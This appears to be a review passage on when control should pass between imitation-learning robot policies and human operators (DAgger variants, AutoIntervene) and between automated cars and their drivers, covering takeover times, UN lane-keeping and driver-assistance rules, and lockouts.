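Unlike the F-16, where a machine takes over from a person, robots that learn by imitation usually have a learned policy as the agent and a human operator as the fallback. The operator takes the controls when the policy has trouble. The operator also teaches the robot, which later trains on recordings of what the operator did.

A policy trained only to imitate recordings of people doing a task tends to make small mistakes that take it into situations the recordings don't contain, where it makes bigger ones. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, give the example of a racing game. If the recordings come only from expert drivers, they contain no spins, so the policy never learns how to recover from one. An operator who takes over after a spin and drives back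 to the track provides an example of how to recover.

The timing of handback affects both the operator's workload and the quality of the training data. If control returns too early, the robot may need help again at once, and the recording may stop before the recovery is complete. If it returns too late, the operator spends time doing things the robot can already do.

### When the operator decides

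Most of these methods descend from DAgger, an algorithm that switches control at random. At each time step, it executes the operator's action with probability β and the robot's action otherwise. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane et al., 2018) argues that people can't drive well like this because some of their steering has no effect, which feels like a delay, and they change how they drive to compensate. In the paper's experiments, β started at 0.85 and then fell, so even at the start the operator kept control for fewer than seven steps at a time on average (1/0.15).

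In their alternative, human-gated DAgger, the operator is also the supervisor:

the operator acts if the state is outside the set that the operator considers safe; otherwise the robot acts

Nobody writes this set down. On the test car, the operator took control by turning the steering wheel and returned it by pressing a button. The obstacles were simulated, and a separate safety driver monitored the car. In simulation, policies trained this way learned faster than those trained with DAgger, and they collided and left the road less often. DAgger also became unstable in later rounds, when the robot had control more often. Kelly and colleagues suspect that the apparent delay had made the operator drive worse.

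The operator has to watch the whole time, and Kelly and colleagues warn that the method is unsuitable where people can't recognise and react to danger quickly. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021) point out in *LazyDAgger* that an operator who returns control has to guess how the robot will behave next. In Kelly and colleagues' driving tests, the operator could see the road, but the robot received only seven numbers, such as its speed and the distance to the next obstacle in each lane, so a situation can look safe to the operator because of something the robot can't observe.

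Kelly and colleagues also recorded how uncertain the robot was at each takeover and used the average of the last quarter of these values as a danger threshold. They did not record its uncertainty at each handback, which could have shown what operators treat as good enough.

### When a learned gate decides

The alternative is for software to call the operator and to end the intervention. Zhang and Cho (2016), in *Query-Efficient Imitation Learning for End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, introduced SafeDAgger, in which a second network predicts whether the robot's action is about to differ too much from that of a reference driver:

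the reference driver acts if the predicted value of ‖a_robot − a_reference‖² exceeds τ; otherwise the robot acts

The same threshold, τ, determines both when the operator takes control and when the policy gets it back, so control can switch back and forth rapidly when the prediction fluctuates around τ. This did no harm in Zhang and Cho's racing simulator, where the reference driver was a program, but a person would find it hard to work with.

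LazyDAgger keeps this trigger and changes the handback rule. While the operator is in control, the system can observe what the operator does, so it no longer has to predict the difference. It also requires closer agreement for handback than for continued autonomy, which creates hysteresis:

- The operator takes control if the predicted difference is at least β_H.
- The robot regains control if the actual difference is less than β_R, where β_R < β_H.

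During training, LazyDAgger also adds random noise to the operator's commands so that the recordings cover more situations. The noise is harmless in a simulator, but it would disturb the recovery near a real hazard.

In three simulated walking and running tasks, LazyDAgger changed control 79%, 56% and 46% less often than SafeDAgger. A trained network played the operator in all three. Hoque and colleagues then had a human operator help a real robot to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with no added noise and no further learning. The counts cover ten trials of each method:

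| Method | Successful trials | Changes of control | Operator actions | Robot actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeDAgger | 2 | 53 | 34 | 108 |
| LazyDAgger | 8 | 21 | 43 | 47 |

Interventions lasted about 1.3 actions on average with SafeDAgger and about 4 with LazyDAgger. Five of SafeDAgger's failures occurred because the trial reached its 15-action limit after short interventions that had not got the robot past the difficult part. Both of LazyDAgger's failures occurred because the gate never triggered a handover to the operator, a problem its handback rule could not have fixed.

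### What an intervention costs

Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, measure the burden on the operator in time steps:

B = C × (L + I)

C is the expected number of interventions in an episode, and I is the number of actions the operator takes in each. L is the latency, the time lost in taking control and giving it back. If L is 20 steps, ten interventions of 2 actions each take 10 × (20 + 2) = 220 steps, while two interventions of 10 actions each take 2 × (20 + 10) = 60 steps. The operator performs 20 actions in both cases, so the two would be equally burdensome if changing control took no time.

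ThriftyDAgger is designed to keep C low. It has two triggers, and a stricter pair of conditions for handback:

- The operator takes control if novelty > δ_h or risk > β_h.
- The robot regains control if ‖a_robot − a_operator‖² < δ_r and risk < β_r, where β_r < β_h.

To measure novelty, the system trains several policies on different samples of the recordings and calculates how much their proposed actions vary. Risk is one minus the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal. The system needs both measures because some familiar situations, such as threading a ring over a cylinder, are still difficult.

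The user sets these thresholds indirectly by choosing an intervention budget, α_h, the share of time steps at which the robot may request help. With a budget of 1%, β_h is the level that risk exceeded in 1% of the states the robot has visited, and δ_h is the corresponding level for novelty. For returning control to the robot, β_r is the median risk in those states, and δ_r is the average difference between the robot's and the operator's actions in the states the operator has visited.

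Because each trigger gets the full 1%, the two together can use nearly twice the budget. In a simulated ring-threading task, novelty caused a takeover in 1.15% of steps and risk in 0.79%. The budget also limits only the number of requests and not the length of the interventions. The burdens below follow from the formula and the published averages for successful training episodes:

| Method | Interventions | Operator actions | Burden if L = 20 | Burden if L = 100 | Later success without help |
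| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SafeDAgger | 3.89 | 19.8 | 98 | 409 | 24% |
| LazyDAgger | 1.46 | 13.2 | 42 | 159 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 1.49 | 20.3 | 50 | 169 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 0.88 | 43.6 | 61 | 132 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger burdens the operator less than SafeDAgger once the latency exceeds about 8 steps, but less than LazyDAgger only above about 52. It would suit an operator who has to walk across a warehouse better than one who already has a hand on the controls. HG-DAgger's figures understate its burden because the formula leaves out the time the operator spends watching the robot, about 97 steps per episode.

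ThriftyDAgger's policy performed best without operator help, but it had also received more than three times as many operator actions per episode as LazyDAgger's. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of its advantage came from well-timed interventions rather than from more teaching.

The way the system measures risk may partly explain the length of the interventions. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the robot is certain to succeed. With 100 steps to go, its risk is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63, and with 10 steps to go it is 0.10. A competent robot can therefore be above the median risk early in the task simply because the goal is far away, and the operator has to keep working until the robot is closer to it. Hoque and colleagues note that a designer can change the length of interventions by choosing a level other than the median, but a limit that depended on the stage of the task would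 address the problem more directly.

They also tested the method with ten people, who each looked after three simulated robots while playing a card-matching game. With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 9.2 tasks on average and the participants found 33 pairs of cards. With LazyDAgger, the next best method that left people free to play, the figures were 5.1 and 20.9. With HG-DAgger, participants had to watch all three robots and had no time for the game, yet the robots completed only 5.1 tasks. People are evidently not good at deciding when to take and return control of several robots at once.

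### Gates that learn from the operator

Novelty measures don't always match an operator's judgment of when to intervene. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, describe a simulated drive in which the car in front turned suddenly. The expert judged intervention necessary, but the novelty measure did not exceed its threshold. Later in training, the measure triggered a request for help on a curve that the robot could already handle.

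Their method learns a score for each action the robot might take. Training pushes the score towards +1 where the robot's action differs from the expert's by more than a limit, ε, and towards −1 for the expert's own actions. A further step passes high scores back to the moments before a mistake, so that the gate can call for help in advance. The conditions are:

- The expert takes control if the score is above β, the 95th percentile of scores in states the robot has visited.
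- The robot regains control if ‖a_robot − a_expert‖² ≤ ε, where ε is the average difference in the expert's recordings.

After 2,000 steps of expert help, the robot completed 82% of test drives without assistance, compared with 58% for ThriftyDAgger and 84% for the expert. Without the part of the method that passes scores back to earlier moments, the robot completed only 57%. But the expert was a trained network, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that they did no tests with people.

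They argue that the robot will request less help as it improves, because its scores will fall. But they also keep recalculating β from the current scores, so if every score falls, β falls too, and about 5% of the recorded states still exceed it. Requests become rarer only if the robot spends less time in such states. In the driving task, the expert controlled the robot for 24% of training steps, slightly more than the 21% under ThriftyDAgger, but in a simple grid world the expert did so for only 9%, compared with 27%.

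Average disagreement is also a questionable standard for handback, since a robot that usually disagrees with the expert has a high average and so regains control easily. If the average squared difference is 0.04 and steering runs from −1 to 1, the robot can regain control while its steering differs from the expert's by 0.2, a tenth of the full range. ThriftyDAgger sets its limit on disagreement in a similar way, but it also requires low risk.

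Xue, An and Yan, in *Policy Optimization under Imperfect Human Interactions with Agent-Gated Shared Autonomy*, drop the comparison of actions altogether, because operators get tired, misjudge danger or work over a slow connection. They train a gate to estimate the long-term value of each choice:

- The operator takes control if Q(s, operator) > Q(s, robot).
- The robot regains control after T steps.

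With each intervention, the operator tells the gate whether the request was justified and whether their driving was better than last time. The robot receives a penalty of −1 for the last action before each takeover, so it learns to avoid situations that lead to takeovers. Because it doesn't copy the operator, it doesn't pick up the operator's bad habits.

The handback rule is the crudest in this section, since it tests neither the situation nor the robot. The operator's period of control, T, was 4 steps in the simulated walking tasks. After a handback, the robot acts for at least one step before the gate can call the operator again, so in the worst case control could alternate between four steps by the operator and one by the robot. The average score for Hopper, a one-legged simulated robot, fell from 94 to 31 when T rose from 4 to 10. Xue and colleagues suggest that long interventions take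 the robot away from the situations it needs to learn about and give an imperfect operator more time to end the run by mistake.

They also had students operate a simulated car by keyboard with random delays. The resulting policy completed 40% of test drives, while no alternative completed more than 19%. The students were involved in 40% of the training steps, whereas the human-gated methods needed the students' attention throughout. But the policy's safety cost, which reflects collisions and departures from the road, was 5.8 per test drive, higher than for several methods that completed fewer drives.

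### Checking the robot's proposals in the background

Biré and colleagues have another reason to avoid comparing actions, which is that skilled people often do different things in the same situation. Their method, RND-DAgger, measures only how unfamiliar the state is. It trains one network to reproduce the output of another, whose weights are random and fixed, on the recorded states. The error, m, is small for states like those in the recordings and larger for others:

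- The operator takes control if m > λ.
- The robot regains control after W consecutive steps with m ≤ λ.

The waiting period W restarts whenever the state becomes unfamiliar, so it guarantees a run of familiar states, which a fixed dwell time would not. But the robot may still act wrongly in a familiar state.

*AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) checks both the state and the robot's proposed actions. The robot has two arms and three cameras, and its policy plans 100 actions at a time. To control the robot, the operator moves a second pair of mechanical arms, which the robot's arms copy. While the policy is in control, this second pair follows the same commands as the robot's arms, so the operator can start a correction without first moving the pair into position.

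The monitor has a memory of all the runs on which the policy trained. Each entry contains the camera images at one moment and the next 40 actions. At each check, the monitor:

1. finds up to 16 entries whose images look most like the current ones, judging each entry by its worst-matching camera;
2. compares the first 40 actions of the policy's proposal with the actions in those entries, separately for each arm;
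3. selects the three entries with the closest actions for each arm, and keeps those of the arm that matches less well;
4. calculates a visual-support score from how similar their images are, and an action-risk score from how far their actions differ from the proposal.

It accepts the proposal if visual support is high enough and action risk, averaged over up to five checks, is low enough.

While the operator acts, the policy keeps making proposals in the background, and the monitor checks them 30 times a second. If the monitor accepts two in a row, control returns to the policy. While the policy is in control, the monitor checks its proposals 5 times a second and calls the operator if it rejects two in a row.

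The monitor also searches its memory differently depending on who is in control. Before handing control back to the policy, it searches the whole memory, because the operator may have completed part of the task or undone it. While the policy is in control, the monitor searches only short windows of the most similar runs, and these windows can move forward but not back. Otherwise, a robot that kept missing an object could go on matching the recordings of people reaching for it.

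Tang and Zhi set separate thresholds for takeover and handback by running the monitor on six successful held-out demonstrations. Each takeover threshold rejects the worst 5% of scores, so 90% to 95% of checks on a good demonstration pass. Each handback threshold rejects the worst 30%, so only 40% to 70% pass. To regain control, the robot must therefore score better than a substantial part of a successful human demonstration.

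They tested the system on seven tasks, such as folding a towel or packing a box and closing its lid. After each of two rounds of interventions, they retrained the policy and measured how often it succeeded without help:

| Training data | Average success | Extra operator time per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial demonstrations only | 30.9% | none |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | 466 s |
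| Two rounds, operator decides | 68.6% | 180 s |
| Two rounds, AutoIntervene decides | 80.0% | 123 s |

Each average covers 175 test runs, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the last two rows. AutoIntervene did better on five of the seven tasks and was one run out of 25 behind on each of the other two. Tang and Zhi think that operators who decide for themselves when to return control keep it too long after a recovery, which fills the training data with things the robot can already do. This is plausible, but the times don't prove it, because the two systems also intervened at different moments. In two longer tasks, three rounds raised success from 28% to 88% and from 8% to 48%.

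The table counts only the time when the operator was in control. An operator whose hands are already on the controls loses little time in each change of control, but one who is elsewhere, or a driver who has stopped watching the road, may need much longer. The burden formula would count that delay as latency.

### A direct test of handback

Tang and Zhi also tested the changes of control themselves. As the robot was about to open a box, they moved the box by 5 centimetres so that the robot's grasp would fail. The operator put the box back and guided the gripper to the lid, at which point control should have returned. Each method had ten such runs and ten undisturbed ones:

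| Monitor | Failures caught | Correct takeovers, of all takeovers | Correct handbacks, of those due | Correct handbacks, of all handbacks | Undisturbed runs interrupted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AutoIntervene | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| LazyDAgger | 40% | 100% | 0% | none made | 80% |
| RND-DAgger, W = 5 | 80% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 90% |
| RND-DAgger, W = 30 | 80% | 16% | 75% | 12% | 90% |
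| AutoIntervene without visual support | 0% | none made | none due | none made | 0% |
| AutoIntervene without action risk | 90% | 100% | 56% | 56% | 0% |

LazyDAgger never returned control in this test. The operator's actions during the recovery were very different from what the policy proposed, so the difference stayed above the handback threshold. The system was comparing continuous movements of two arms, and a person putting a box back has no reason to move like a policy that is trying to open it. In the fabric test, where each action was a single choice of where to grip the fabric and how far to pull it, LazyDAgger returned control after about four actions.

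RND-DAgger had the opposite problem. Soon after a handback, a small rise in novelty could push it over the single threshold and trigger another call to the operator. A longer wait delayed the handback but did not prevent these repeat calls.

AutoIntervene's monitor performed worse when either of its two scores, visual support and action risk, was removed. Without visual support, it missed every displaced box, because the policy kept proposing a normal grasp. Without action risk, it still detected most failures, but only 56% of its handbacks were correct, because the scene could look right again before the policy was proposing the right action. In a separate test with a lowered object, the monitor detected every failure when its search windows moved forward, but only 30% when they did not.

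These are small samples from one step of one task. Even if AutoIntervene interrupted 26% of undisturbed runs, it would have a 5% chance of interrupting none in a sample of ten. Tang and Zhi also adapted the rival methods to their robot, and interruption rates of 80% and 90% suggest that the thresholds did not suit that robot. Higher thresholds would have made LazyDAgger interrupt less and return control more readily, but it would then have missed even more failures.

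### Where agreement and familiarity mislead

Apart from Xue and colleagues' fixed period, the automatic handback rules in this section assume that a robot is fit to resume if it agrees with the operator or if the situation resembles past successes. Rules that check the robot's proposed actions have an advantage over rules that test only the situation, because the robot has to produce an acceptable action from its own sensors. If low sun is still blinding a camera, AutoIntervene's image comparison will probably fail.

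But agreement between the operator and the policy is weak evidence when the task is easy. Once past a stopped lorry, a driver and an automated system that can't recognise stationary lorries would both steer straight along the empty road, so the system would regain control with the fault still there.

The result also depends on which actions the designer compares. Zhang and Cho compared only steering and ignored the brake, so their measure would show perfect agreement between a driver braking hard in a straight line behind a lorry and a system about to drive into it. False agreement could also arise if the operator pauses to look at a stuck robot, since both are then commanding no movement.

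Disagreement between the operator and the robot can be just as misleading. ThriftyDAgger (Hoque et al.) notes that a large difference between their actions matters little while a gripper moves through free space, but can ruin a grasp. If the operator would pass an obstacle on the left and the robot on the right, a rule that requires agreement withholds control even though the robot is safe.

A different weakness of familiarity is that hazards become familiar with repetition. Xue and colleagues point out that a dangerous region may no longer register as uncertain after a few visits. RND-DAgger retrains its novelty measure on the operator's recordings, so each rescue makes similar situations look more familiar, whether or not the policy has learned to handle them. AutoIntervene is less exposed to this because the policy's planned movements also have to match. However, it compares only images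 and planned movements, so a bag heavier than those in the recordings may look the same and lead to the same plan until the robot tries to lift it.

AutoIntervene's check is also brief. The 40 actions it compares cover 1.3 seconds, and the two acceptances it requires can be a thirtieth of a second apart, when the images have hardly changed. In the handoff test, the operator had also returned the box to its expected position, and resemblance to past successes is most reliable in that case. The monitor did not call the operator again after those handbacks, which is encouraging. A harder test would leave the box out of place, so that the policy had to handle the change that had made it fail.

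ThriftyDAgger's handback rule is the only one here that combines agreement between the robot and the operator with an estimate of the risk that the robot will fail the task. Removing the risk estimate lowered success without help from 73% to 49%, but it was removed from both the trigger and the handback rule, so the drop may not be due to handback alone. The estimate is learned, so it may be wrong in the unfamiliar situations where the operator is most needed. Actions that the robot proposes but never carries out can't show whether it would succeed, and UniIntervene++ probes the robot's current competence for a similar reason.

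### Few operators and mild hazards

Most of the evidence comes from simulated operators. Zhang and Cho used a program, Cai and colleagues used a trained network, and Hoque and colleagues used a network for LazyDAgger's walking and running tasks. These operators never tire or need time to work out what is happening. The ThriftyDAgger study had ten human operators, aged 18 to 37, who supervised each method for only 350 time steps. Tang and Zhi leave a wider range of operators to future work.

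The hazards were also mild. A premature handback usually meant a dropped peg or a crumpled towel, and the operator could try again. Hoque and colleagues assume in LazyDAgger that the robot can pause while it waits for the operator, which a car on a motorway cannot safely do. The robots in the ThriftyDAgger study stood idle for about 26 steps on average, partly because one operator can't help two robots at once. Where waiting is dangerous, the robot also needs an automatic fallback to keep it safe until the operator is ready.

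The burden formula reflects the same mild setting, since it counts the operator's time but not the harm from a bad handback. Suppose ten more steps of operator control would cut the chance of failure after handback from 5% to 1%. The extra time is worthwhile if a failure is worse than losing 10/0.04 = 250 steps of the operator's time. A crumpled towel is probably less bad than that, and a collision far worse, so a threshold that works well for towels could be much too lenient for a car.

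## Whether the person is ready to take or give up control

When an automated car on the motorway signals the driver to take over, a driver who has been reading has to notice the signal, look up, work out what the traffic is doing, choose a response, put the book down and reach for the wheel and pedals. Their driving may then be unsteady for a while, which the burden formula used in robot teaching doesn't account for.

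### How long drivers take

Takeover time is the time from the request to take over, or from the hazard if there is no request, until the driver first steers, brakes or presses a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The overall average was 2.72 seconds. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 54 metres in that time, in addition to the 40 metres it needs to brake.

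The average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, partly because the experimenters allowed very different amounts of time. The longest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Drivers with time to spare check their mirrors or adjust their seat before they take the wheel, so the overall average doesn't measure how long a driver needs or how long a designer should allow.

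Comparisons within the same study are more informative:

| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time |
| --- | --- |
| More time available | +1.35 s |
| Holding a device, such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free | +0.29 s |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration instead of sight alone | −1.41 s |

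The figures for closed eyes, traffic and the type of request each come from five or fewer studies. The size of the phone effect also depends on the method. When Zhang and colleagues fitted one statistical model to all the data, holding a device raised the predicted time by only 0.56 seconds, from 2.15 to 2.71.

A supervisor needs to know how long the slowest drivers take, but the evidence on them is thin. Studies usually left out people who never responded, and only five of the 129 studies used a real car. In situations where drivers took longer on average, their times also varied widely, so a designer who adds a fixed safety margin to the average will allow too little time in those situations. Zhang and colleagues say their analysis can't establish how much time is safe.

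Most of these experiments tested urgent situations, but *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) studied 26 drivers who resumed or gave up control when the car prompted them and no hazard was near. The changes of control took substantially longer than earlier publications had reported, and significantly longer when the drivers had been reading a newspaper.

### How long the driving takes to settle

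A driver can have a short takeover time and still drive badly. Many studies count the takeover as complete when the driver has turned the wheel by 2 degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way, so they would record a panicked swerve as a fast response.

Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to manual*, measured how drivers behaved when automation returned control to them. Drivers in a motion-based simulator travelled along a motorway with automation that steered and kept to 70 mph. The automation switched off every six minutes in one drive, and in another it switched off when the driver had looked away from the road ahead for 10 seconds. After each switch-off, the driver had control for a minute.

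For about the first 10 seconds, drivers made few steering corrections. The car also stayed fairly steady in its lane, probably because they had hardly begun to steer. Corrections and sideways movement then rose sharply and settled only after 35 to 40 seconds, in which time a car at 70 mph travels more than a kilometre.

Drivers steered better when the automation switched off at regular intervals than when it switched off after they had looked away from the road for a long time. Merat and colleagues attribute this to predictability. But in the second case the system handed over control only to people who were not watching the road, so their inattention could explain the difference just as well. The samples were also small. The paper reports on 37 drivers, but the statistics for lane position imply that only 20 were included in that analysis.

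The earlier rules work differently when the fallback is a person who needs 40 seconds to settle into driving. If the supervisor returns control to the automation after 20 seconds, it uses only the worst part of the human's driving and adds two changes of control. A dwell time, which sets a minimum period before control can be returned, would help, as long as the automation can still intervene while the driver settles. Fuchs and colleagues trained their manager with simulated drivers who need no time to settle, so nothing in its training would teach it to allow for this delay.

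### Planning for a driver who may not answer

A system that asks a person to take over also needs a plan for when the person doesn't answer. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy, a sequence that specifies who may decide and for how long. It can include actions that allow more time for the decision. Their software assistants arranged meetings for a research group, and each could postpone a meeting while waiting for its owner to reply. A car can similarly slow down to give the person more time to respond.

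In a simplified form with discrete time steps and a deadline T, the value of asking and waiting is:

Σ P(answer at t) × [V_person − W(t)] + P(no answer by T) × [V_system − W(T)]

V_person is the value of the person taking over, V_system is the value of the system acting alone at the deadline, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until time t. The sum runs over the steps before the deadline.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s asks its driver to take over 400 metres before roadworks that its automation can't handle. Braking at 4 m/s² takes 50 metres, so the car can wait 17 seconds before it must start braking to a stop in its lane. Stopping there carries a penalty of 10 units because other vehicles may hit the car. Pulling into a lay-by carries a penalty of 4, and a takeover carries none. There is a 5% chance that the driver is asleep and will never answer. Otherwise, a driver who has not yet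 answered has a 25% chance of doing so in each second.

| Seconds without an answer | Chance that the driver is awake | Chance of an answer by 17 s | Expected cost of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 95% | 94% | 0.6 |
| 4 | 86% | 84% | 1.6 |
| 8 | 66% | 61% | 3.9 |
| 10 | 52% | 45% | 5.5 |

If the car reaches a lay-by after 8 seconds, waiting is still slightly better than pulling in. After 10 seconds, it should pull in, partly because less time is left but mainly because an awake driver would probably have answered by then. After 10 seconds, a planner that assumed the driver was awake would put the chance of an answer at 87% and the penalty for waiting at 1.3, so it would drive past the lay-by.

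The answer also depends on how well a late takeover goes. If a driver who takes over after 8 seconds enters the roadworks before settling, and this adds a loss of 2 units, the expected loss from waiting at that point rises to 5.2, so the car should pull in then.

*Hierarchical Approach to Transfer of Control in Semi-Autonomous Systems* (Wray, Pineda and Zilberstein, 2016) extends this kind of planning to a whole journey. The upper level of the model chooses the route and who should drive each part of it. The lower level plans each change of control. It can't observe the driver's state of mind directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible state and uses these to choose how to alert the driver in the time left. Because the two levels are linked, the car can avoid a road on which an unanswered request would leave nobody able to drive. Both models depend on accurate estimates of how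 likely drivers are to respond, and the takeover studies are a poor source for these because they leave out the people who never responded.

### What the rules for automated lane keeping require

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) turns this problem into fixed times. It covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. The January 2023 version sets out this sequence:

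1. The system issues a transition demand, which asks the driver to take control. For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. For an unexpected event, it must come as soon as the system detects the event.
2. The system keeps driving and may slow down. It must make the demand more insistent within 4 seconds.
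3. If the driver has not taken over, the system starts a minimum risk manoeuvre, at the earliest 10 seconds after the demand began. After a severe failure it may start at once.
4. The manoeuvre brings the car to a standstill with its hazard lights on, normally braking at no more than 4 m/s². The driver can still take over while this happens.

At 130 km/h, a car covers 361 metres in 10 seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop if it brakes at 4 m/s². Unless it slows down earlier, it must issue the takeover demand for a planned event more than 520 metres ahead. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time but well below the settling time that Merat and colleagues found, so a driver who takes over within that time may still be unsteady when the car reaches the event.

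The 10-second minimum is close to the best choice in the roadworks example, but it would be too long for a driver who was already likely to be asleep. If there is a 50% chance that the driver is asleep, the expected cost of waiting is 5 units from the start, and the car should take the first lay-by it can. The regulation is meant to prevent this by requiring the system to check the driver throughout the journey. At least two signs, such as blinking and deliberate head movement, must each have shown within the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. If they haven't, the system warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds it issues a transition demand. A system that used the full 30, 15 and 10 seconds could drive for 55 seconds after its driver fell asleep before it began to stop. At 130 km/h, that is about 2 kilometres. This is acceptable if the automation is working well, but less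 acceptable if the driver falls asleep just as the automation reaches its limits.

### When the automation may drive again

Under the United Nations rule, the system must switch off after a minimum risk manoeuvre, and nobody can reactivate it until the engine has been restarted. If the system performs an emergency manoeuvre, braking or swerving to avoid an imminent collision, it must continue to operate once the risk has gone.

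The regulation is therefore stricter after a driver ignores a request than after the automation nearly hits something. This makes sense if another car cut in and the automation was not at fault, but less sense if the automation detected a stationary lorry only at the last moment. A collision, or any fault the system detects in itself, leads to a transition demand, but a near miss alone does not.

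Whenever a driver switches the system on, all of these conditions must hold:

- The driver is in the seat, belted and available to take over.
- The system has passed its self-check and has no fault that affects its operation.
- The road and the conditions are suitable.
- The system that records changes of control is working.

Most of the handback rules in robotics and control engineering test the situation, the agent or both. This one also tests whether the fallback is ready, which matters because a sleeping driver can't take over, however well the automation is working. Its test of the agent is weaker. The self-check tests for faults and loss of sensor range, so software that has never recognised stationary lorries could pass it every time. The engine restart also adds little evidence. It requires a deliberate act and perhaps a pause, but a tired driver may still be tired afterwards.

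### When the driver commits the violation

Driver assistance reverses the roles, because the system monitors whether the driver is paying attention while it helps with steering and speed. The driver remains responsible throughout, so looking away for too long or ignoring warnings is a violation by the driver. The system can't simply take full control in response, because assistance systems are not designed to handle every situation.

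*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) requires driver-assistance systems to monitor the driver's hands, eyes or both, and to warn a driver who seems disengaged. If the driver does not respond to escalating warnings, the system must bring the car to a safe stop. The regulation acknowledges that such monitoring detects only physical signs. A driver can look straight ahead and hold the wheel while thinking about something else.

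A lockout goes further by withholding the assistance for a time. It is useful mainly as a deterrent, but it is an odd response to inattention because it gives an inattentive person more to do. Switching off steering assistance while the driver is still looking at a phone would be dangerous, so the lockout should begin only once the driver has taken the wheel or the car has stopped.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because the controls on Autosteer, its lane-centring function, might not be enough to prevent misuse. The software update that followed added more prominent warnings and a two-stage suspension rule. A driver who ignores several warnings loses Autosteer for the rest of the trip, and five of these forced disengagements suspend it for a week. Switching it off voluntarily doesn't count toward the five. Unlike the filters that judge each moment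 separately, this rule takes past violations into account.

In April 2024, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into whether the update was adequate, partly because cars that had received it were still crashing. The update had not solved the problem, but the suspensions may still have reduced it. Finding out would require a comparison with similar drivers who faced the same warnings but no suspension.

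The simulator study by Merat and colleagues gives some evidence that even a short lockout can change behaviour. Drivers who looked away for 10 seconds lost the automation for a minute. They could be locked out up to nine times in a drive, but only one driver reached nine, and by the third lockout about half had learned to keep the automation on by watching the road. The study didn't compare lockouts with warnings alone, and drivers may behave better in a laboratory than on the road. Because the lockout depended on where drivers looked, it taught them to keep their eyes on the road, but they may not have paid more attention to it.

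Drivers could get the automation back after one minute without showing that they were attentive. The car only had to be near the centre of its lane and moving sideways at a "small" speed, which the paper gives as 2.5 m/s. That figure may be a misprint, because a car drifting that fast would cross a motorway lane in about a second and a half.

### Correcting a driver without taking over

A system that is good enough at avoiding hazards can correct the driver's action instead. In *AI Co-Drivers Shouldn't Drive You Off the Track*, d'Oleire Uquillas describes a 2025 experiment by Oh, Lidard and colleagues at Princeton University and the Toyota Research Institute. The 83 participants drove in a realistic racing simulator. One group had no safety system, one had a system that overrode the driver at the last moment, and one had a system that made smaller corrections earlier.

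The third system learned a value Q(s, a), the future safety margin after action a in state s. The best margin still attainable is V(s) = max Q(s, a). At each moment, the system picks the action closest to the driver's own that doesn't let the margin shrink too quickly. A simple version of the condition would be:

Q(s, a) ≥ (1 − κ) V(s)

With κ = 0.2 and a best attainable margin of 10 metres, the system would not change an action that kept a margin of 9 metres. If the driver's action would leave only 6 metres, the system would choose the nearest action that left 8.

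Both systems made driving safer, and the gentler one had almost no failures. Its users also felt more in control and drove more smoothly than those with the last-moment override. The F-16's designers started recoveries as late as they could to avoid annoying pilots, but an F-16 recovery takes over completely, so starting it early disrupts the pilot much more than an early nudge disrupts a driver. The nudges also avoid the handback problem, because the driver never loses control altogether. d'Oleire Uquillas doesn't report whether people came to rely on the corrections, or how they drove once the system was off, and both would matter on a road.

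### Mode confusion and over-reliance

After several changes of control, a driver may lose track of who is doing what. An assistance system can be switched on but in stand-by, and so not steering. Suppose a driver wrongly believes it is still steering as the car enters a bend with a radius of 500 metres at 20 m/s. If the car goes straight on, it will be a metre off its line after 32 metres, or 1.6 seconds. That is less than the average takeover time, and this driver has not been asked to take over.

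The United Nations regulation on driver assistance requires the system to alert the driver immediately when it goes into stand-by because it has exceeded its limits. Manufacturers must also prevent rapid switching between stand-by and active assistance, known as chattering, but the regulation specifies no margin or waiting time. When the driver switches the system off, the car must not automatically switch to another system that keeps steering or controlling speed.

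Over-reliance is harder to regulate because, as the regulation itself warns, drivers trust an assistance system more and supervise it less as it improves. Practice at taking over helps. Drivers in the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed took over about a second faster the second time, but both takeovers happened in the same experiment. A driver who has to take over only once a year gets almost no practice and a great deal of evidence that watching is unnecessary. Switching the automation off at regular intervals would provide practice, but Merat and colleagues consider it impractical.

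### When people give control back after a failure

If the person in control also decides when the automation may resume, returning control depends on trust. In *Trust, Self-Confidence, and Operators' Adaptation to Automation*, Lee and Moray (1994) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant whose controllers they could switch between automatic and manual. In general, the operators used automatic control when their trust in it exceeded their confidence in their manual control, and manual control when the reverse was true. Trust and self-confidence, together with each operator's bias towards automatic or manual control, accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much they used the three automatic controllers.

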